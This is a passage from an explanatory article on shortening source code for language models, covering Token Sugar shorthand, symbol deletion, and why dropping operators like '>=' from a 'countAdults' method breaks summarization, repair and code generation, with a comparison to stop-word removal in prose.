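The savings are much smaller than with deletion. Token Sugar shortened source code by up to 15.1%, or by more than 22% when combined with a compact version of Python's grammar. Models trained on the shorthand used up to 11.2% fewer tokens to write programs, and solved almost the same share of problems on the first attempt as models trained on ordinary code. But a model has to learn the shorthand in training.

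Removing keywords and symbols alone saves less in Python than the Java figures suggest. Sun and colleagues found that these made up only 25.5% of the tokens in a large collection of Python code. Python needs fewer brackets and semicolons, and the tokenizer they used splits long names into several tokens, which raises the share of names.

### Where deletion fails

Deletion fails when the answer depends on what the missing tokens expressed. These three versions of `countAdults` become identical once their symbols are gone:

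| Condition | Summary suggested by the name | Result for ages 18, 30 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| `age >= 18` | Counts the adults | 3 |
| `age > 18` | Counts the adults | 2 |
| `age < 18` | Counts the adults | 0 |

A model that sees only the remaining 18 tokens can give the usual summary, but nobody could reliably predict the code's result from them. Numbers are just as important, because if the deletion also removes the number 18, the age limit could be 16 or 21.

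Program repair is especially vulnerable to token removal because the fault may be the operator itself. Someone who changes `>` to `>=` has to see which one the code contains. A summary can even hide the fault. All three versions of the method have the same name, so a model that relies on the name will describe what the programmer intended even when the code is wrong.

Generated code has to be complete, because a compiler will reject a program over a missing bracket that a reader could ignore. When models copied stray spaces from damaged HumanEval prompts into their programs, success rates fell almost to zero. A tool could restore many brackets automatically, but it would have to guess any missing operators.

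### Whether prose is really different

Text can also lose many words without changing a classifier's answer. In *FrugalPrompt*, dropping a fifth of the tokens hardly affected classification but greatly lowered accuracy on reasoning problems. Code tasks that need only the topic likewise tolerate token removal better than those that need exact relations.

Comparing the published losses directly would exaggerate the difference between text and code. Deleting stop words lowered scores on multiple-choice questions more than deleting symbols lowered CodeBERT's search score. But the questions often depend on exact wording, while code search depends mostly on topic, and CodeBERT also benefited from retraining. It would be fairer to compare code search with sorting news by topic, or deleting stop words from maths problems with deleting symbols from programs whose output a model must predict.

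Code and English probably still differ somewhat. Java's grammar requires most of its brackets and separators, so they add little to the rest of the code. English stop words include "the", which is often easy to restore, but also "not", "from" and "no", which usually aren't. In `countAdults`, only three of the 21 symbols are operators, which a programmer can identify in advance. A deletion tool for code could keep every operator and still remove nearly half of this method's tokens. A stop list can likewise exclude "not" and "from", but whether "to" or "of" matters depends on the sentence.
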